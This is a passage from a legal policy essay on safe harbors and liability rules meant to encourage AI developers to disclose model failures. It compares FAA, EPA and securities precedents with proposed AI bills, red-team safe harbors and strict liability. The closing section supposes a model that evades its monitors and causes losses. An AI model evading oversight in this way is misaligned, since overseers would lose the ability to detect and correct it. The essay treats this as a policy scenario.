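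The Court thought Congress could reasonably believe that the rule would lead to more diligent surveys and safer roads. It didn't need proof that this had happened, and the case contains none. States also had to survey their roads to get the funding, so any improvement might have come from the funding rather than the legal protection.

### Companies that report their own pollution

A policy that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000 lets a company avoid much of the penalty for breaking environmental law by reporting itself. The company must normally report the violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. If it meets the other conditions, the EPA waives the part of the penalty that reflects how serious the violation was, or 75% of that part if the company didn't find the violation through a systematic audit. The EPA can still collect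 whatever the company saved by breaking the law, and the policy doesn't cover repeated violations or those that caused serious harm. It also doesn't prevent private lawsuits, such as one by a neighbor whose well is contaminated.

During the 1990s, about half the states passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits out of court, reduced penalties for violations that companies disclosed, or did both. The EPA opposed keeping audits out of court because doing so could hide evidence that regulators and the public needed.

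In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel studied which facilities used the EPA policy. Facilities were more likely to report a violation if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. This makes sense, because the promise of a lower penalty gives a company little reason to report if it doesn't expect to be caught. Facilities were also more likely to report if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

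Regulators also seem to have rewarded disclosure with fewer inspections. Stafford found in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007) that facilities that reported hazardous waste violations were less likely to be inspected soon afterwards. A company could exploit this by reporting a minor violation to keep inspectors from finding a worse one. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that most of the disclosures were sincere. But these facilities chose to take part, and their managers may already have been planning to clean up.

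### Company forecasts and cyber threats

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 is the closest precedent for protecting what a company publishes. Companies had complained that shareholders would sue them if they missed a published forecast. The act protects a forecast from private federal securities suits, but not from government cases, if the company labels it as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. A forecast without such warnings is still protected from private suits unless the investor proves that the company knew it was false.

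In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) studied several hundred computer and drug companies. In the year after the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 passed, more of these companies published earnings and sales forecasts, and they published them more often. The increase was larger at companies that had faced a greater risk of being sued. A general trend, such as the technology boom, wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, so this is some of the best evidence that fear of liability had been suppressing disclosure. But the act also made securities suits harder to bring in other ways, so its protection for forecasts may not explain the whole increase.

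The requirement for meaningful warnings also seems to have produced useful information. In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Nelson and Pritchard examined the risk warnings that companies published before regulators made them compulsory. Companies more likely to be sued listed more risks, revised the wording more from year to year and used more readable language. Legal protection required specific warnings, and the threat of lawsuits gave these companies a reason to seek it.

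The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server, with the government or one another. Yet in 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of these signs shared through the government's automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The inspector general found that a major federal contributor had stopped taking part because of security concerns, and that the department had done too little to recruit others.

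The legal protection didn't change in those years, so it can't explain the fall. Companies also share a lot of information privately, which doesn't appear in the government's figures. But the decline shows that a reporting system can fail for practical reasons even while its legal protection stays in place. Companies deciding whether to build their procedures around the act now also can't be sure how long it will last. Congress let the act expire as scheduled in September 2025, then revived it that November for less than three months.

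### When protection increased reporting

The clearest successes gave reporters a predictable benefit. A pilot who meets the four conditions knows the FAA won't suspend their license, and a factory manager can look up how much of a penalty the EPA will waive. A hospital that sends an analysis to a patient safety organization, by contrast, has to guess whether a state court will read the privilege broadly. That uncertainty matters most for the worst errors, which are the most likely to end in court.

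Legal protection makes disclosure less risky, but people and organizations also need a reason to disclose. Pilots knew that the FAA might find out about a mistake anyway, and the facilities Short and Toffel studied had often just dealt with an inspector. Companies that published forecasts could attract investors. Hospitals got little back from the national database, and fewer of their reports reached it.

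Michigan's program and NASA's system both protected individuals who made reports while still allowing someone to act on the information. Michigan's health system took responsibility in its own name, and NASA shared the lessons without naming the pilots. Apology laws protected doctors less, because they covered only what a doctor said, and the doctor had to say it directly to the person most likely to sue. If the patient hadn't noticed the injury, having that conversation could be riskier for the doctor than having it used as evidence.

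Legal protection also did little where people hadn't recognized the problem. The hospital staff who didn't regard most injuries as reportable needed a better definition of harm. The developers who left the default text in their model cards on Hugging Face probably needed one too.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a use bar (a rule that keeps a report out of evidence) on how much an organization tests. The road rule has the most similar purpose, but the evidence for its effect is only that Congress expected one. The forecast study measured publication rather than research, and a forecast is much cheaper to produce than a serious safety test.

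### How AI differs

NASA can hide a pilot's identity because thousands of pilots make similar mistakes. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and those models are well known. If an anonymous report said that a leading chatbot began recommending dangerous drug doses after an update in March, journalists and lawyers could probably work out which company wrote it. Removing the date and the type of failure would protect the company better, but engineers elsewhere would then learn as little from the report as hospitals do from the national database.

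System cards are also public, while most of the successful reporting systems are confidential. If a rule barred system cards as evidence, a family could still read one, recognize what had happened to their child and look for other proof, as a patient can after an apology. The rule might therefore protect a developer less than its lawyers expect. The 1995 forecast law did increase public disclosure, but it protects only predictions. It would not protect a statement that a model fails in 1 of every 50,000 medical conversations, because the developer has already measured that rate.

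A larger difference is who gives something up to protect disclosure. When the FAA waives a suspension or the EPA reduces a penalty, the government gives up punishment it could have imposed, and both agencies exclude the most harmful cases. If a law kept an AI developer's test reports out of lawsuits by injured users and the families of people who have died, those plaintiffs would lose evidence so that other users might be safer. Guillen lost evidence in a similar way, but he could still get the sheriff's crash reports. The patient who took the wrong dose would still have the chat log, but a user whose harm built up over years might have no comparable record.

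AI also has no equivalent of NASA's role or of the EPA's inspectors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or corporate accounts. Outside testers usually get access through private contracts, and the developer can influence what they examine, when, and what they publish. Even with legal protection, a developer that thinks nobody else will find a failure has less reason to report it than a factory that has just been inspected.

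Brundage and colleagues also warn that a change to a model can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A county's survey of dangerous intersections remains useful for years because an intersection stays dangerous until somebody rebuilds it, but a protected report about a chatbot may describe a version that no longer exists by the time another company reads it. A developer that wanted to keep its protection current would have to test and report again after every significant update.

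## Proposed safe harbors for AI developers who disclose

Legislators and researchers have proposed several kinds of legal protection to encourage AI developers to disclose failures. Some proposals would protect the developer from lawsuits or penalties. Others would protect only the developer's reports, or the outsiders who test its models. A few would change liability rules so that knowing about a failure matters less. California passed the best-known bill in September 2026, after removing the bill's original protection for developers.

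The designs differ most when a developer knows of a failure it can't fix. Suppose the developer in the medical example discovers after launch that its model recommends dangerous doses in 1 of every 50,000 medical conversations. Filters miss most of the dangerous answers, and retraining might not help. The developer could publish the failure, keep it quiet, or withdraw the model from medical use and lose a profitable business.

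### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025 on June 12, 2025. The bill would make a developer immune from civil suits over its model's errors, but only where a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using the model to serve a client. It sets four main conditions.

- Before release, the developer must publish a model card that covers the training data, the test methods and results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards.
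- It must also publish the system prompt and other instructions that shape the model's behavior, including its guidance to human raters. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.
- It must give professionals clear documentation of the model's known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses.
- It must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode.

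The immunity doesn't cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Where it does apply, it overrides state law.

Suppose a hospital doctor prescribes a dose that the model recommended, and the dose injures a patient. If the developer had documented the dosage failure, the patient couldn't sue it for negligence. The patient could still sue the doctor, whom the developer had warned. But a careful doctor might miss an error that appears once in 50,000 conversations and wouldn't be negligent for missing it, so the patient might recover nothing. A patient who had used the chatbot alone could sue the developer as before, because no professional was involved. For the same reason, the bill would not have affected the Raine family's suit.

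This developer would have a good reason to tell doctors about the failure, since it would get immunity only if it did. Its lawyers might still worry about the exclusion for recklessness. The documentation proves that the developer knew of the danger, and the patient could argue that it should have withdrawn the model from medical use. But recklessness generally requires failing to take a precaution whose burden is small compared with the danger, and withdrawal would be a large burden on both the developer and the patients the model helps.

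Under the 30-day rule, a developer loses its immunity only if a missing update causes harm after the deadline. If it discovers a failure mode on March 1 and that failure injures a patient on March 20, it keeps its immunity even if it told nobody, unless its silence was reckless.

Developers might also try to gain immunity with boilerplate. To prevent this, the bill requires a model card at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. But if the peers all publish the same vague paragraph, as developers on Hugging Face often do, that paragraph arguably meets the standard. The bill also requires developers to document only the failure modes they know about, so a developer that never tested for dosage errors could be immune from liability for those too.

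The patient's lawyers would respond by searching in discovery for an internal report of a failure that the developer had left out of its documentation, to prove that it knew more than it had documented. The RISE Act would therefore make it much safer to publish a finding, but riskier to record one without publishing it. These incentives are sensible for a company that has already run a test, but they give a company little reason to run one.

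*Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a page in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, offered AI developers immunity from liability for some "critical harms". It defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would be immune if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, published a summary of its risk assessments,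 and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill, according to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*.

This definition doesn't cover the dosage failure. But suppose the developer knows of a way around the model's safeguards on weapons and can't fix it. It could release the model, publish a summary with the details redacted for security, and owe nothing if terrorists then used the model to kill 100 people, unless a court found the release reckless. If they killed 99 people and injured nobody else, ordinary negligence law would apply. So the bill would have denied compensation only to the victims of the worst disasters, and developers would have had less need to insure against those disasters.

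The last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page is the bill's return to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026. Illinois instead enacted a law that requires large developers to get independent audits. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

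### Protection for certified developers

Under the RISE Act, a court would judge a developer's documents only after someone was hurt. Supporters of private governance want experts to examine the model earlier. The government would approve private organizations that set safety standards and check models against them. Developers that volunteered for these checks and passed would get some legal protection. Academics and civil society experts who supported California's SB 813 argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies to regulate it well.

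State senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, and Fathom, a nonprofit that hoped to become a certifier, sponsored it. The bill's legal protection shrank as it went through the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the first two versions in the table, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of the law.

| Version | Effect when someone sues over an injury |
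|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a complete defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified model took due care, until it sees contrary evidence |
| Law signed on September 9, 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The March 2025 version would have protected companies that used a certified model as well as its developer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee imagined a company that notices serious problems in certified driving software, puts its cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer, because neither had meant to hurt anyone. The committee also thought companies would avoid examining certified models for dangers, so that nobody could show they had caused an injury on purpose.

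In the dosage case, the developer would have had to tell its certifier about the failure, so at least one group of experts would have known about it. But if the certifier let the model keep its certificate, the injured patient would have had no claim. The public might not have heard about the failure either, since the certifier's annual report to the state would have contained mostly aggregated information.

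That arrangement also depends on how rigorous the certifier is. Developers would choose their certifiers, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee expected certifiers to lower their standards to win clients. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were qualified. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's approval, but the defense depended on whether the model had a certificate when the injury happened.

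The final law has some safeguards against this. State officials must consider an organization's independence before approving it, and a developer can't make its payment to the organization depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues propose going further by creating a body to inspect the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its board would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. This should make a captured auditor easier to catch, but it wouldn't compensate a patient who had already lost the right to sue.

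Certification can also displace insurance, because a developer immune from injury suits has little reason to buy liability insurance. An insurer pays when it misjudges a risk, so it has a reason to keep checking the model. Under SB 813, the harshest penalty for a certifier that misjudged a risk was losing its designation. For this reason, Trout and colleagues support clearer liability statutes but warn against "blanket immunity in exchange for certification."

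The April 2025 amendments removed most of the protection. An injured person already has to prove that the developer took too little care, so a presumption of due care that contrary evidence can rebut adds little to the defense. In the dosage case, the developer's own report of the failure might be enough to rebut the presumption. It would have helped most when a developer had a certificate and no damaging reports.

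The bill then stalled. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported in October that Fathom planned to bring it back with a different form of legal protection. By July 2026, the bill mostly concerned standards for AI auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB813* records final votes of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate.

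The law takes effect on January 1, according to Senator McNerney's office, but the state has until January 2028 to decide how to choose auditors. No developer has to hire one. If the developer in the dosage case does, it can tell the jury that it had an audit, and the patient can tell the jury what the audit found. The law doesn't make the findings confidential, so the patient loses nothing. The developer gains a little, because a judge can't exclude the audit as irrelevant, but if a company has a failure it can't fix, its lawyers may not think that gain is worth the risk of hiring an auditor.

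Other states are still pursuing the idea. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would license verification organizations, and Citizen Portal reports that a witness told an Ohio committee that a draft provision would give verified developers a rebuttable presumption in court. Fathom (2026) announced in April that Virginia had ordered a study of the approach. Fathom also reports that Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill with a voluntary pilot program.

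### Lower penalties and outside auditors

A state could instead reduce the penalties it imposes on developers that report their own failures, as the EPA does for companies that report their own pollution. Patients could still sue for compensation. An independent auditor could confirm that the developer had reported all the failures it found and was correcting them.

The reduction would have to save developers enough money to influence their decision to disclose. The maximum penalty for a first violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, so a 75% reduction would save a developer at most $750,000. That would do little to reassure a company that fears paying one injured user $40 million in compensation and punitive damages. In the EU, where a company with $20 billion in revenue could face a $600 million fine, the same reduction could save it up to $450 million.

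Copying the EPA's 60-day deadline for correcting a violation would also exclude the developer in the dosage case, because that failure has no fix. An AI version would have to accept some other response, such as blocking medical questions or showing a prominent warning. Otherwise, the safe harbor would give companies no reason to report failures they can't fix.

Developers may soon have outside auditors anyway. The White House said on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These voluntary commitments to the White House can't create a privilege or change the rules of evidence, so a patient's lawyers could probably subpoena the auditors' findings.

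In the closest precedent, *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to let an accounting firm withhold its papers on a client's taxes from the Internal Revenue Service, partly because an independent auditor has a duty to the investing public. An AI developer could have its lawyers hire the auditor and then claim privilege, but because it would already have promised the government an audit, it would struggle to show that it wanted the audit for legal advice.

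The audits could therefore strengthen the case for punitive damages. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full audit report to the company's board and relevant executives, and publishing a summary. If the report described the dosage failure, the patient could use it to show that the board and executives knew about it. Executives who expect this might ask for a narrow audit or an oral report.

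Anthropic has proposed giving evaluators more freedom than that. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes its framework, which recommends that the law require independent evaluators for advanced models. The evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, including any concerns about the developer's conduct. Confidentiality rules would cover trade secrets and security, but developers could not keep a failure confidential just because it was embarrassing. The framework deals with catastrophic risks, so its evaluators might never look at medical advice.

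### Protecting a report without protecting the facts

A law could also leave liability rules unchanged but limit how plaintiffs use a developer's reports. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate catastrophic risks from AI, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. The experts asked what protects a developer, evaluator or government body that discloses a danger before anyone has a way to reduce it. Jackson and colleagues warn that without protection, people may have strong reasons to suppress the information. They recommend safe harbors for good-faith reporting but don't draft a rule.

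One possible safe harbor is a use bar, which would limit how a developer's disclosures can be used against it in court. How much this would weaken an injured patient's case depends on whether the bar covers only the developer's report or also the facts in it. For example, a developer might report that its model recommends dangerous doses in 1 of 50,000 medical conversations. A court can keep that report from the jury and still let the patient use other evidence to prove that the model does this, that the developer's staff knew by a certain date, and that the model gave this patient a dangerous dose.

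| Rule | Can the patient get the report? | Can the patient show it to the jury? | Can the patient use test logs and question the testers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report is not an admission of fault | Yes | Usually, as evidence of the facts in it | Yes |
| Use bar | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privilege | No | No | Yes |
| Bar on the report and anything found through it | Possibly | No | Only if the report didn't lead the patient to them |

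The last rule comes close to protecting the facts themselves. It resembles the criminal law rule in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), under which prosecutors who compel a witness to testify by granting immunity can later prosecute that witness only with evidence from a source independent of that testimony. A patient would have great difficulty showing that kind of independence once the developer had published its report, because everyone who read it would know what to look for.

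Under an ordinary use bar, the patient in the dosage case would still have the chat log. The patient's lawyers could demand the test logs and ask the testers under oath what they found and when they told their managers. The patient would have a fair chance of winning compensation, but punitive damages would be much harder to win because the lawyers would have to rely on executives' memories instead of a dated report.

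All this assumes that other records exist. If a developer wrote its analysis only in the protected report and deleted the test logs, protecting the report would protect the facts too. A developer could also attach ordinary engineering records to the report and claim that the bar covered them. The law would need to require developers to keep the original logs and to exclude from protection any document that exists independently of the report, as Congress did for hospitals.

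A use bar would also have to account for people injured after the report. Suppose the developer reports the dosage failure to a regulator in March, does nothing else, and a patient takes a dangerous dose in November. The March report is the best evidence that the developer ignored a known danger for eight months. Barring it would help shield the developer from claims by the people the report was supposed to help. The bar could instead end after a fixed period, such as 30 days, unless the developer had warned users or reduced the risk. A developer that used its own report as evidence of its care should also lose the protection.

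With those limits, the developer would be more likely than it is now to report the failure, especially to a regulator or a confidential database. Publication is less certain, because a use bar wouldn't stop a patient from reading a public report, realizing what had caused the injury and hiring a lawyer, and it wouldn't stop customers from leaving. The workshop's participants favored different levels of detail for different audiences. They also wanted an organization independent of government and industry to pass information between companies, and cited NASA's aviation reports as a model. Engineers at other companies might then learn about the dosage failure without patients finding out.

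Trout and colleagues want governments to change liability and discovery rules so that companies have less reason to hide what they learn. But they doubt that any voluntary system will persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputations, so they would also require companies to disclose severe incidents. In a compulsory system, developers would have to file a report anyway, but a use bar would encourage them to explain the cause fully instead of writing the least that the law allowed.

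### Protection for outside testers

Outside researchers can expose failures that a developer hasn't disclosed, but they face legal risks of their own. A company's terms of service may forbid the testing that reveals a failure, and the company can suspend a researcher's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that major developers promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith and in the public interest.

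The California report that preceded SB 53 recommended a similar safe harbor for testers, but the law left it out. Such a rule protects testers from legal action by the developer. Because it gives developers no protection against claims by people their models injure, a legislature can adopt it without deciding whether developers deserve immunity.

Brundage and colleagues propose conditions for a safe harbor of this kind. Testers would have to follow published rules, disclose their findings responsibly, and not take or misuse sensitive information. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits and account suspensions. A court could decide afterwards whether a tester had met the conditions. Developers can make the same promises on their websites without waiting for a law, as many software companies do for people who report security flaws.

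If an outside researcher found and published the dosage failure, patients would learn of the danger and could still sue. The developer would have received a warning, so it couldn't easily claim ignorance later. A developer that expected someone else to find the failure would also have more reason to disclose it first.

A rare failure is hard to find from outside the company, however. A researcher would need about 150,000 medical conversations to be fairly sure of seeing the dosage failure once. Sending that many automated messages looks like abuse, so without protection the company's systems might block the account long before the researcher found anything. The tests would also cost money. Even with a good safe harbor, outside researchers would find common failures more reliably than rare ones, and they could not test models that a company uses only internally.

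Paid auditors can see inside the company, but they face a different legal risk. A small auditing firm might be sued for far more than its fee if it approved a model that later hurt people, or if a company blamed a critical audit for a fall in its share price. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may therefore refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They would protect auditors who follow good practice, as long as either the auditor or the developer remains responsible for an injury. In the dosage case, the patient must still be able to sue the developer if the auditor is immune.

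### Changing the liability rule

The proposals above try to make disclosure safer while leaving negligence law in place. Strict liability would address the cause of the problem by making the developer owe compensation regardless of what it knew. In the four-policy example, this removed most of the financial advantage of not testing.

Under strict liability, the patient in the dosage case would be compensated whether or not the developer had disclosed the failure. The developer would pay more than it does now, but it would save money on every injury that a warning prevented. It would probably publish the failure if it expected those savings to exceed the business it would lose by publishing. If users ignored the warning, strict liability would give the developer no reason to publish.

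Reports would still matter under strict liability. The patient must still prove that the model caused the injury, and an internal analysis of the failure could help them do so, particularly when the harm builds up over years. Punitive damages would still depend on what executives knew, unless the legislature limited them too. A report of a failure that the developer ignored would therefore still be a legal risk to the developer, and probably should be.

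The main argument against strict liability is that the developer would pay for the harm its model does without being paid for all the good. A model that saves many patients and injures a few could become too expensive to offer for medical use, even if no reasonable precaution would have prevented the injuries. The developer could raise its prices to cover the claims, as manufacturers do, but that is harder with a free chatbot. The developer might instead stop the chatbot from answering medical questions, and some people would then get worse advice or none.

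Courts could adopt strict liability without new legislation by treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Under the Restatement (Third), such an activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. A developer would have a strong argument that AI is in common use, because more than a billion people use it. A plaintiff could answer that hardly anyone trains the most advanced models. Even then, a dosage error in 1 of 50,000 conversations would probably not be a significant enough risk to qualify.

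Gabriel Weil, the law professor who doubts that negligence law can deal with unpredictable AI behavior, supports strict liability of this kind. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also proposes a new use for punitive damages. Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for or any insurer to cover, so the threat of a lawsuit afterwards can't make a developer careful enough. Weil would have courts award punitive damages for that risk earlier, when the same kind of failure causes a smaller accident.

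As a simplified example, suppose a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident through the same failure.

- $10 trillion ÷ 100,000 = $100 million in expected harm from the disaster
- $100 million ÷ 10% = $1 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happens

Before release, the developer faces a 10% chance of paying $1 billion, an expected cost of $100 million. That equals the expected harm from the disaster, so the developer has a financial reason to take the risk seriously even though it could never pay for the disaster.

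The punitive damages Weil proposes would have to be available without malice or recklessness, which would be a major change in the law. They could also be far larger than the Supreme Court has been willing to accept. If the smaller accident did $10 million in damage, a $1 billion award would be 100 times the compensation. *State Farm* suggests a limit of about nine times in most cases.

This design puts less weight on a developer's state of mind, but it could make the developer's documents more important. A court would need an estimate of the chance of disaster, and the developer's own risk reports would be an obvious source. If the developer raised its estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the award in the example would rise to $10 billion. Its lawyers would have good reason to object to precise estimates, or to any estimate. Courts could reduce this problem by relying on independent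 experts, but they would still need the developer's test results.

The dosage failure would rarely lead to damages of this kind, because an insurer can cover injuries to individual patients. These damages would matter more to a developer that found its model could evade monitoring and didn't know how to prevent it. If the model then caused a modest loss by evading its monitors, the court would also make the developer pay for the much larger loss it had risked. The developer would gain from disclosing the problem only if disclosure helped prevent an accident or if the court reduced the damages because the developer had been candid.

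Insurance could reduce the amount of harm that nobody can pay for. Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading developers form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders, as nuclear power companies have done. The members would share the cost of one another's disasters, so each would want to know about the others' unsolved failures. A developer that couldn't stop its model from evading monitors would have to tell the mutual's experts, even if it told nobody else. Without a new legal privilege, people injured by the model could subpoena that disclosure.
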